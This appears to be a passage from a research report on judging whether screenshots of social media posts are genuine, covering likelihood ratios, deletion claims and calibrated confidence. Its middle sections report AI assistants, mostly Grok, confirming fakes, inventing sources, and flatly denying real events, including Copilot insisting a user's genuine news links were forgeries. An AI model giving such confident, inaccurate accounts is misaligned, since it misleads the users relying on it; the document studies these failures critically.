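In the Old Dominion test, the Wayback Machine had usable copies of 69 of 1,571 tweets, or 4.4%. If the archive's coverage of the post in question is similar, the likelihood ratio for finding no copy is 1 ÷ 0.956, or about 1.05. The chance of a fake rises only from 20% to 21%, so finding no copy is almost no evidence of a fake. If the post is attributed to a head of state and archives hold 95% of that account's posts, the ratio is 20, the odds of a fake become 20 to 4, and the chance of a fake rises from 20% to 83%.

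For a search of the live account, c is the share of genuine posts that are still visible. Wack and Warren found that 11.5% of the posts in their sample had disappeared. If the same share of genuine screenshotted posts disappears, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.115, or about 8.7, and the chance of a fake is 69%. If half of them disappear, the ratio is 2 and the chance is 33%.

| Where the search failed | Genuine posts it would miss | Basis | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fake |
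|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine, ordinary account | 95.6% | Measured on a sample of tweets | 1.05 | 21% |
| Archives, closely watched account | 5% | Assumed | 20 | 83% |
| Live account | 11.5% | Measured on posts that users asked Grok about | 8.7 | 69% |
| Live account | 20% | Rounded up from Pew's sample of tweets | 5 | 56% |
| Live account | 50% | Assumed | 2 | 33% |

Nobody has measured how often screenshotted posts disappear, so even the "measured" rows use a rate from a different group of posts. The 20% starting point is also uncertain.

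The live-account rows hold only if the search finds every post that is still up, and many search tools miss some. If 11.5% of genuine posts have disappeared and a tool finds only 60% of the rest, it misses about 47% of all genuine posts. The ratio then falls from 8.7 to 2.1, and the chance of a fake from 69% to 35%.

The Old Dominion collection provides a rough check on these numbers. Zaki and colleagues traced 272 of their 400 shared screenshots to the live web or an archive. Of the other 128, 69 were fakes and 59 were undetermined. Even if all 59 undetermined posts were genuine, only 59 of 331 genuine posts (18%) would have been missing from both places. Finding no trace was therefore at least 5.6 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine post (the likelihood ratio). At least 69 of the 128 screenshots with no traceable post (54%) were fakes.

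This makes the 50% row look too generous to missing posts, unless archives held about two-thirds of the deleted ones. But the 18% is only a rough guide, because the team may have favoured posts it could trace.

Failed searches also overlap, so an assistant can't simply multiply their ratios. Suppose archives and news reports each pick up 80% of a president's posts. If they miss posts independently, they both miss only 4%, so the ratio for finding nothing in either is 25 and the chance of a fake is 86%. But they may both miss the same posts, those the author deletes within minutes, in which case the ratio stays at 5 and the chance at 56%. Likewise, if a user says, "I looked on his page and it isn't there," and the assistant checks the same page, it confirms the user's finding but doesn't add a new one.

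### When the odds of finding a post are unknown

Strevens raises a problem for all such calculations. The chance that an expedition would miss a real fossil depends on how the animal lived and died, what happened to its remains and where the team dug. Scientists will disagree about each of these, so they can agree that finding nothing counts against the animal's existence without agreeing on how much. Strevens thinks that agreement on the direction alone is worthless, because nobody can then tell whether the animal never existed or the team didn't look hard enough.

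A successful search is easier to interpret than a failed one. An authentic archived copy of a post proves that the post existed, however unlikely that seemed beforehand, just as a fossil proves that an animal existed.

The objection is a good one, because the live-account rows in the table range from 33% to 69% depending on a number that nobody has measured. Taken to its conclusion, though, it means that no amount of fruitless searching ever counts as scientific evidence, which Strevens, who is interpreting the slogan and not defending it, calls "rather extreme". Searching for posts is also easier than searching for fossils in one respect, because a searcher can test the search on posts known to be genuine.

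For example, the searcher could pick 20 live posts from the same account and month and look for each in the archive. If the archive holds 19 of them, its coverage of that account is probably high. If it holds only one, a missing copy is almost no evidence that the post never existed. Twenty posts give only a rough estimate, and errors matter most when coverage is high, because coverage of 95% gives a ratio of 20 and coverage of 85% gives less than 7. The estimate is also likely to be too high for a deleted post, because archives had less time to save it. Zaki and colleagues plan to consider how often an author posts and how often archives capture the account when judging posts that leave no trace, but they describe that work as unfinished.

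Brewer instead objects that Sober's approach makes weak evidence easy to ignore. For example, geologists disagree about when the Earth's plates began to move. Some of the rocks that moving plates produce are missing from the older record, but much else from that period has also been lost, so on Sober's account the gap is only weak evidence that the plates were not yet moving. Brewer argues that the gap is still useful because it leads geologists to test their assumptions about what survives.

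Brewer discusses an argument by the geologist Robert Stern that if evidence survives from before and after a period, it should also have survived from the period itself, so a gap in the middle is probably real. The same reasoning applies well to archives. If an archive saved an account's timeline shortly before and shortly after the supposed time of a post, the post's absence is stronger evidence that it never existed than if the nearest captures were months apart. But as Brewer notes, some event may have destroyed evidence from the middle period alone. Deleting a post does this, so an archive will have the post only if it saved a copy while the post was up.

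### "He often deletes his posts"

Gizmodo quotes Grok's first answer about the Musk screenshot as calling it "consistent with Musk's pattern of deleting controversial posts". Musk does delete posts, but the post would be missing whether he had deleted it or someone had invented it.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, criticises a much more consequential argument of this kind. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that a secret network was waiting for the right moment. Yudkowsky replies that a network might hold back, but sabotage is even less likely if there is no network. The lack of sabotage therefore made a network less probable.

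Some commenters on the post thought this was unfair to Warren. They pointed out that he could have been weighing three possibilities: no saboteurs, disorganised saboteurs and a disciplined network. Disorganised saboteurs would probably have done something by then, so the absence of sabotage did favour a disciplined network over disorganised saboteurs. Others replied that it was even stronger evidence that there were no saboteurs.

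Both sides are partly right, and the same three-way split shows the error in Grok's answer. Suppose there are 1,000 screenshots, 200 fake and 800 genuine. If 11.5% of the genuine posts have been deleted, 92 are gone and 708 are still up. A search that finds nothing rules out the 708, leaving 200 fakes and 92 deleted posts. The failed search therefore raises the chance that the post is real but deleted from 9% to 32%, while lowering the chance that it is real at all from 80% to 32%. An assistant that notices only the first change will wrongly conclude that the failed search makes the post more likely to be real.

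If the author habitually deletes posts, the 92% chance of a fake falls. If the author deletes half of everything, 400 genuine posts are missing and the chance is 33%. If the author deletes 90%, it is 22%. Even if the author deleted every post, it would be 20%, the starting figure. The habit can cancel the effect of a failed search, but it can't make the post more likely to be real than it was before the search. The Musk image came from an account that posts satire, so its chance of being fake started much higher than 20%, and no deletion habit could have lowered that starting figure.

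"Often" is also vague when applied to someone who posts as much as Musk. Gizmodo reports that he often posts hundreds of times a day. If he posted 200 times a day and deleted four, people would see him deleting posts daily, yet 98% of his posts would stay up. He may well delete a larger share of his controversial posts, but Grok didn't give that share, which is the one it needed.

A better version of Grok's argument is that someone who often deletes controversial posts must often write them, and so may have written this one. But this argument is about what the person tends to post, so it belongs in the starting estimate of whether the post is real. A reputation for reckless posts also weakens the argument, because it makes that person's posts easier to forge.

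### Deletion claims that resist checking

The person who forged the Musk reply often adds "this post has been deleted" to an image. An assistant should treat that label as one more claim by whoever made the image. If it accepts the label, it would expect to find nothing on the live account even if the post were genuine, so searching the account, the most useful check available, no longer helps to identify a fake. In the example above, the chance of a fake would fall from 69% back to 20%.

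Honest people and forgers both label screenshots "deleted." Nobody seems to have counted how often the label appears on genuine images and how often on fakes, so it should not change an assistant's estimate of whether the post is real. It is better to check places that the author's deletion doesn't affect, such as archives and other people's accounts.

If those are empty too, people tend to add that the author deleted the post before any archive saved it, anyone replied or a reporter noticed. This is possible, but each added detail fits fewer genuine posts. If one in ten of the posts that disappear do so within the first minute, the story fits about nine of the 800 genuine posts. With the same 200 fakes, the chance of a fake is then 96%. Yudkowsky's warning applies to anyone who keeps extending the story: "if you are equally good at explaining any outcome you have zero knowledge".

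The view count in a screenshot may contradict the claim that the post was quickly deleted. A post that vanished within a minute is unlikely to have had two million views, and one with that many views should have left traces elsewhere. Gizmodo recommends checking the view count for this reason. Grok counted the engagement figures in the Musk image as evidence that the post was real. But fake figures would be no reason to believe the image, and real ones would mean that many people had seen the reply, which would make it stranger that nobody could find any record of it.

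### Traces on other accounts and in the news

Deleting a post doesn't delete what other people wrote about it. Zaki and colleagues show a post by the chef Gordon Ramsay that quotes another user's post. The other user later deleted the quoted post, but Ramsay's stayed up, with a notice where the quotation had been. Since nobody can quote or reply to a post that never existed, a quotation like this is strong evidence that the missing post existed, though it may no longer show what the post said.

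Gizmodo's article tests the idea on a Musk post that its writer captured in November 2023 and that Musk later deleted. A search on X for one phrase from the post, "What say you major brands?", found several accounts, apparently bots, that had repeated the words. One result linked to the original post, which led to an error page, and Gizmodo treats this as confirmation.

A dead link is weaker evidence of a deleted post than it looks, because an invented address would also lead to an error page. Checking the date encoded in the post ID helps, but a careful forger could work out an ID that fits the claimed date. Several unconnected accounts repeating the words before the screenshot began to spread would be much harder to fake. Later reactions provide little evidence, since people may be responding to the screenshot itself.

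The same post shows how little missing news coverage can mean. Gizmodo found no news report that quoted it, although it was genuine and Musk is one of the most famous people in the world. He posts too much for reporters to cover everything. Missing coverage was stronger evidence against a screenshot in which Trump appeared to post "STOP TALKING ABOUT EPSTEIN", with five exclamation marks, because reporters would have quoted that from a sitting president within the hour. Trump soon expressed a similar sentiment in a real post, so anyone who searched for the topic rather than the exact words could have mistaken coverage of that post for confirmation of the fake.

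The longer a post goes without news coverage, the stronger the evidence that it never existed. If a screenshot shows an outburst by a president, ten minutes without a news story is weak evidence, but a week without one is close to decisive.

### Whether deletion shows guilt

People often treat deletion as a confession. American law has a related idea, the adverse inference, which lets a court presume that evidence was unfavourable to the side that destroyed it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, sets strict conditions for electronic information. The party must have had a duty to preserve the information for a lawsuit and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information must be impossible to restore or replace. Even then, the court may presume that the information was unfavourable only if the party meant to stop the other side from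 using it in the case.

In a note quoted in Utah Courts' *URCP Jan 25 Agenda* (2017), the committee that drafted the rule explained that carelessness isn't enough because information lost by accident could have helped either side. In the terms used here, an accidental loss is about equally likely whether the evidence was good or bad, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Deliberate destruction is more likely if the evidence was bad.

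The Second Circuit's *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) applied the rule to a missing video. Richard Hoffer had sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for using excessive force during his arrest. One officer testified that he had used his taser twice, that each use generated a video, and that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer asked the trial judge to tell the jurors that they could hold the loss against the officers. The judge refused, partly because there was no "clear evidence" that the first video had ever existed. The officers had also not tried to hide that the taser was used twice. The appeals court upheld the decision and confirmed that negligence does not justify the inference.

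An adverse inference helps a court guess what a lost item contained, once the court accepts that the item existed. When people argue about a screenshot, they usually disagree about whether there was ever a post. Anyone who says "he deleted it, so he must have something to hide" is assuming that there was a post to delete.

Even when an archive proves that somebody posted and then deleted something, the deletion is weak evidence of motive. Most people have no duty to keep their posts. *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter* (2022) sorts deleted tweets using seven categories of regret from earlier research. The categories include attacks on people or groups, typos and factual errors, personal details the author wished to take back, and agreement the author later withdrew. Zaki and colleagues add that staff often run the accounts of celebrities and politicians, so the person named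 may not have known about a post until it caused trouble. They suggest that the user whom Ramsay quoted may simply have wanted the criticism to stop.

An author may delete a post out of embarrassment or to hide something. To tell which, an assistant would need other evidence, such as an explanation from the author or proof that the author denied a post that an archive shows to be real. Without that evidence, it can report that the author removed the post and say that the reason is unknown.

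## How AI assistants have judged evidence they could not check

An assistant judging a screenshot can wrongly tell the user that something fabricated is real (a false confirmation), or that something real is fabricated or never happened (a false denial). Grok made both mistakes in the summer of 2025, first with the Musk screenshot and then with its own deleted post.

Other assistants have made them too, mostly when people asked about news photographs, videos and recent events. These cases are indirect evidence about screenshots of posts, but the assistants faced much the same problem. They had an item of unknown origin, training data that ended before the event, and a search that might find nothing.

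### Fakes that assistants called real

In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a trial under conditions close to those an AI assistant faces when judging a brand-new screenshot. Just before publishing an article, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim being checked and put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Google's Gemini. At that point, a search could not find Full Fact's own answer. The reporters asked again once the article was online.

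In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. It counted errors by claim, so one entry often covers several models. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real, which counts as one error. Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before publication. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the trial can't provide an error rate.

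In 14 of the 33 cases, at least one model accepted a fake picture or video as real. Many of the others involve real footage that a model assigned to the wrong place or event. A few are closer to the question a screenshot raises, which is whether somebody really published certain words. Gemini 2.5 Flash described statements that City of York Council never made. Grok claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said Britain had "lost its moral compass". When the reporters asked again after publication, Grok dropped the quotation but denied that Mamdani was the mayor. Grok also denied a real promise by Reform UK to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

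OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. Full Fact used the companies' APIs, which are meant for software developers, and OpenAI replied that this isn't the ChatGPT most people use. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the images or videos themselves. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said its website "consistently debunked" the same claims.

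Google's retest is less reassuring than it seems because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when Gemini could probably have found Full Fact's published articles. OpenAI's point about links is stronger, since a model that can't open a link hasn't seen the picture, but its answer should make that clear. When the reporters asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT instead matched it to a clip from an Israeli news outlet and gave a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv.

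An assistant can also invent a source for a fake. After an attack on a train at Huntingdon, in eastern England, an AI-generated picture of an injured passenger circulated online. According to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025), Grok said it "appears to be a genuine photo". The AI summary in Google Lens, a picture-search tool, called it a still from a BBC report and linked to a BBC article about the attack, but there was no evidence that the picture came from the BBC.

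DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* contains the most detailed record of one assistant judging one fake. It draws on about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the June 2025 war. The fake was an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, that got more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times.

Before a community note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. If its replies were independent, two users who asked before the note appeared had about a 43% chance of getting conflicting answers. Other replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok cited lettering that read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

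Grok's answers improved after the note appeared. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and did so 67 times, so the improvement came mostly from a check that X's users had done. Some replies after that still called the footage real.

DFRLab also found that Grok contradicted itself about who ran an account, which matters even when a post is still online. @IRIran_Military labelled itself a commentary account. Grok called it the official account of Iran's military in one reply and said it was not in another.

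Grok did not always guess. According to one viral post, Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, was secretly working for Israel and was now safe there. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about the post and found that Grok consistently replied that it couldn't verify the claim. That was better than guessing, but an investigator following the Berkeley Protocol would have looked at the poster's earlier posts and could have told users that the same person had previously made the same post as an April Fool's joke.

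In the sample that Wack and Warren studied, Grok rarely declined to judge a post (2.1% of posts) and named or linked a source in only 30.4% of its answers.

### Real events that assistants called fake

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later WIRED asked chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that any "sensational claims" the user had seen were probably misinformation. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot avoided the mistake.

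The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and WIRED called the false denials "expected behavior". In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism explains them differently. When the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the problem was ChatGPT deciding inconsistently when to search.

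Searching is slow and expensive, so chatbots don't do it for every question. An automated system determines whether to search from the question's wording and context, and companies don't disclose how it works. It may skip the search and rely on the model's training data when only a search could give the right answer. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which the Tow Center takes to mean that Perplexity put less computing power into the answer.

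The retest doesn't prove the Tow Center's diagnosis, because the Tow Center may have tested a repaired product. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the failure and thought OpenAI had already patched it. But OpenAI couldn't have trained a new model in two hours. More likely, the company had adjusted when ChatGPT searches, or ChatGPT ran a search this time without any such change. Both explanations fit the diagnosis.

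Marcus blames the underlying model, which has no information about events after its training. That explains the wrong answer, which went uncorrected because there was no search.

An assistant can also deny an event after the user has supplied evidence for it. *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro* (Coleman, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a user's conversation with Copilot four months after the raid. The user gave Copilot links to and screenshots of stories from The New York Times and the US Department of War. Copilot insisted that the sites weren't real and that the Department of Defense was not called the Department of War.

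This is one user's account. The only reply on the forum is AI-generated and appeared 16 seconds later, so it isn't evidence of what went wrong. If Coleman's account is accurate, Copilot treated the department's new name as a sign of forgery even though the name was correct. A genuine screenshot of a recent post may contain a job title, product or abbreviation that the model has never encountered, and none of these is a reason to doubt the screenshot.

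Copilot had more reason to doubt the screenshots than the links, and it could have settled the matter by opening a link, if that version could open links.

Grok's false denial about a protest in Boston spread much further. On 18 October 2025, the American channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large crowd at a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. Grok repeatedly told users that the footage was from 2017. BBC Verify traced this claim to a proposed community note that X had never approved. The note listed three links about protests in 2017, none of which supported the claim.

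CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identifies the note's author as an AI bot called "Zesty Walnut Grackle". In a case of circular reporting, the bot made an error, Grok repeated it, and people shared screenshots of the unapproved note and of Grok's answers as evidence against MSNBC. CJR reports that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the note.

Journalists refuted the claim in several ways. BBC Verify ran reverse image searches on multiple frames and found no copies from before the protest. Because such searches can miss old footage, it also compared the clip with local media footage, which showed the same signs, tent and stage. In *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, Jacobson and Tuquero (2025) used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had broadcast the footage at about 11:35 that morning. Four Boston-area stations had aired similar views that day. Lead Stories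 used landmarks to show that the 2017 protest had taken place in a different part of Boston Common.

A similar failure had occurred a month earlier. London's Metropolitan Police posted footage of a "Unite the Kingdom" rally, and Grok told at least one user that it showed an anti-lockdown protest from 2020. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* notes that Grok gave other users the correct date.

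### Verdicts that barely separate real from invented

To know how much an assistant's verdict is worth, we need to count its answers on both genuine and invented material, not just list its errors. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested four models this way on financial news from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They used 975 short passages, one in five from invented news reports and the rest from genuine ones. They showed each model one passage at a time, gave the date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The models couldn't search.

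The last column divides the first percentage by the second.

| Model | Invented passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Likelihood ratio of "fabricated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5 |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1 |

Three of the models flagged every invented passage, but they also flagged so much genuine news that a verdict of "fabricated" was weak evidence. On the pooled figures, that verdict raises the chance that a passage is invented from 20% to about 35%.

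The models rarely called an invented passage genuine, so a verdict of "genuine" was much stronger evidence. They were about 26 times as likely to give that verdict to a genuine passage as to an invented one (the pooled likelihood ratio).

This is the reverse of the TextFake results, where general AI models rarely called a real image fake and often missed the fakes. In that test the models judged how an image looked, while Zhang and Stadie asked about events the models had no information about. A screenshot of a recent post involves both problems, because a forgery may look fine and a real post may have content that seems suspicious. An assistant's verdict could therefore depend on whether it gives more weight to the image's appearance or to the post's content.

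When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was invented, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models could therefore detect differences between invented and genuine news, but they were bad at deciding how suspicious a single passage had to be before they called it fabricated. Someone with one screenshot can't offer an assistant this kind of side-by-side comparison.

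These results come from whole invented news reports, not social media posts, so the exact ratios don't apply to posts. The test also excluded searching, which an assistant can often do. It shows that an assistant's verdict is unreliable when based on reading alone.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) compared Grok and Perplexity with professional fact-checkers. The February version of their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, drew on nearly 1.7 million requests to the two assistants on X. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren quote later figures, based on 188 posts, in which the gap between Grok and the fact-checkers fell from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. Both sets of ratings concern whether posts are accurate, not who wrote them.

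Grok did better through its API than as the public bot on X, so using an API doesn't necessarily make a model look worse. This weakens OpenAI's argument against Full Fact's trial, though ChatGPT may differ from Grok.

When the two bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. A user who asks a second assistant may therefore get a contradictory answer.

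In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed participants' beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

### Why the errors happen

A model's training data end at its knowledge cutoff, but the model may be wrong about when that was. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events, told them to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know, and looked for the date when their accuracy collapsed. Grok 4's knowledge ran out in late 2024, as its maker had declared, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023.

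Models also differed in how often they declined to answer questions about the period after their cutoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of these questions and Grok 4 declined 77%, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32%, even though it had very little information about the period. Newer models have since superseded all of these.

A fact-checker who hasn't heard of an event looks it up, but in the Maduro case ChatGPT treated its lack of any record of the raid as if it had already searched for news of one and found none. The missing record was not evidence that the raid hadn't happened, because training data that ended in 2024 could not include events from January 2026.

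Some AI-written community notes made a similar mistake. CJR describes one about an incident from September 2025 in which the bot added that Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021.

Assistants also mistake plausibility for evidence. When users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it called the footage real and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had accurately reported the conflict, but their reports didn't show that the video was genuine. People make fakes about events that are in the news, so reports of missile strikes are about as likely to accompany a fake video as a real one (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

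Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told BBC Verify that chatbots combine their training data with what they find online to produce the most plausible answer. When that information is inadequate, as with new footage of a protest, that answer can be wrong. Training can also reward chatbots for guessing rather than admitting ignorance.

Investigators avoid this mistake by tracing the item itself. For the Tel Aviv video, they would look for the earliest copy and for other footage of the same street. When the item is a screenshot of a post, news that its supposed author was in a quarrel that week can make the post plausible, but it would make a forgery just as plausible.

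The user's framing can also influence the answer. Users usually comment on the screenshots they send, and a comment like "look what she posted before she deleted it" assumes that she posted it and then deleted it, which is what the assistant is supposed to check. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested how text can distort what a model sees in an image. They paired each of 499 pictures that defy common sense with a question whose obvious answer was wrong, then added a false sentence that supported that answer.

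Another method had two steps. The model first described the picture without seeing the false sentence, then compared its description with the sentence and answered. The figures are accuracy scores.

| Model | Picture only | With false text | Description first, then false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
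| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

Image models don't simply accept whatever text comes with a picture. GPT-5.1 did extremely badly with the false text, but the other five models scored higher with it than with the picture alone. That may be partly because the prompt with the text told them to trust the picture, which the picture-only prompt didn't do. The wording of the false text also mattered. On a subset of 100 pictures, with new false sentences written by a different AI model, GPT-5.1 scored 68%.

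Describing the picture first helped five of the six models. An assistant could do the same with a screenshot, writing down the handle, date and words before considering the user's story. This would help it catch misreadings like Grok's imaginary "Beirut Airport" lettering. It would help much less in deciding whether the post was genuine, because the picture usually doesn't show that.

Investigators guard against framing by considering multiple hypotheses, as the Berkeley Protocol recommends. An assistant can likewise treat "she deleted it" as only one hypothesis among several.

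An assistant that searches can still rely on bad sources. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that a chatbot answering a question about the past day's news must judge sources of uncertain quality and reconcile conflicting accounts. In the MSNBC case, Grok found a draft note through search but failed to check whether the links in the note supported its claim. Full Fact found a Gemini model claiming that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linking to the kind of fake news article the charity regularly debunks.

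The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models did poorly at predicting the ratings but improved when given evidence that the researchers had selected. Someone asking about an obscure deleted post has no such evidence to offer.

### What newer tests have found

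The most encouraging recent test is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR. In mid-July, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, put 30 questions to each of six popular chatbots, all with web access. The questions covered 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. Each narrative had one neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

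The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reach the right conclusion. All six chatbots rejected the premise of the monastery question, so a leading question doesn't always mislead an assistant. The chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than a page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Microsoft Bing's failed more often than they succeeded.

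Full Fact's findings were much gloomier than NPR's, but the two tests measured different things. NPR's test used 15 narratives that had already spread on websites and social media, all of which NewsGuard had fact-checked. Full Fact asked its first questions before its own fact-checks were available.

Full Fact's follow-up questions suggest that this difference matters. When asked again after publication, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself. Other mistakes persisted, and two Gemini models still called a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission real. A new screenshot of a little-known person's post is much closer to the cases in Full Fact's first round, except that a fact-check may never appear.

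Questions about the Iran war were also hard for Full Fact's models. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the volume and reach of manipulated content as far greater than in earlier conflicts.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests, so the error rates describe older systems:

| Evidence | Date | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | June 2025 | Grok on X |
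| Renault and colleagues | February to September 2025 | Grok and Perplexity on X |
| Tow Center | January 2026 | ChatGPT |
| Full Fact's trial | From February 2026, for five months | ChatGPT 5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 |
| Lai and Huang | April and May 2026 | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four others |
| NPR | July 2026 | Six chatbots that the public uses |
| Zhang and Stadie | 2026, on news from February to July | GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and two others |

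Newer models will probably misread fewer pictures and search more reliably, but those improvements can't extend a model's knowledge past its cutoff or recover a post that nobody saved. Full Fact says no independent public body systematically checks these services, and it has started its own benchmark. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, and that the second answer is usually better. His advice fits what happened with the Musk screenshot, where Grok backed down after a user urged it to do better. But a second attempt using the same inadequate sources may repeat the first answer or, as with Mamdani, replace one error with another.

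Some of the failed answers in NPR's test included the right doubts but raised them too late. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such report, and the claim came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI did mention that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, and a user could easily have stopped reading by then.

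## How to state an uncertain judgement

If an assistant finishes its checks and puts the chance that a screenshot is fabricated at 70%, it can mislead the user by sounding either more or less certain than that.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) illustrates this with a weather forecaster, an example from Dawid (1982). At a minimum, the forecaster's average prediction should match the share of days on which it rains. Dawid's stricter test is that it should rain on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance, about 70% of the days given a 70% chance, and so on. Likewise, about 70% of the screenshots that an assistant calls "70% likely to be fabricated" should turn out to be fabricated.

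The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, gives a forecaster a reason to state its real probability. The penalty for one forecast is:

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the probability of fabrication an assistant states and the outcome, which is 1 if the screenshot is fabricated and 0 if it is genuine. If the real chance of fabrication is 70%, an assistant that says "fake" with certainty gets a penalty of 0 seven times in ten and 1 three times in ten, an average of 0.30. An assistant that says "70%" gets 0.09 when the screenshot is fabricated and 0.49 when it is genuine, an average of 0.21.

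| Stated chance of a fake | Expected penalty if the real chance is 70% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.70 |

If p is the real chance and q the stated one, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on what the assistant says, and it is zero when q equals p. If the assistant believes 70%, hedging to 50% adds as much to the expected penalty as exaggerating to 90%.

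Calibration isn't enough by itself. About 20% of the resolved screenshots in the Old Dominion sample were fake, so an assistant that answered "20% likely to be fake" every time would be perfectly calibrated on that sample, but useless, because it would give the same answer about a satirist's forgery and a tweet that is still online. Its average penalty would be 0.16. Suppose another assistant rated 800 of 1,000 such screenshots 5% likely to be fake and the rest 80% likely, and both figures proved right. It would be just as well calibrated, but its average penalty would be only 0.07.

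Nobody can judge calibration from one answer. If an assistant says 70% and the post turns out to be genuine, 70% may still have been the right figure. A user who asks about a single screenshot cannot tell whether the assistant is habitually overconfident.

### Words for probabilities

Intelligence analysts have argued for decades about how to express such estimates in words. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) begins with an officer describing the results of a photographic reconnaissance flight. The officer states that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, then adds that it is "almost certainly a military airfield". The photographs show the runway, but the officer has inferred who uses it. Similarly, an assistant can read the words in a screenshot but has to infer who wrote them.

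American analysts now have a fixed scale. It comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for all US intelligence agencies:

| Chance | Permitted terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance; remote |
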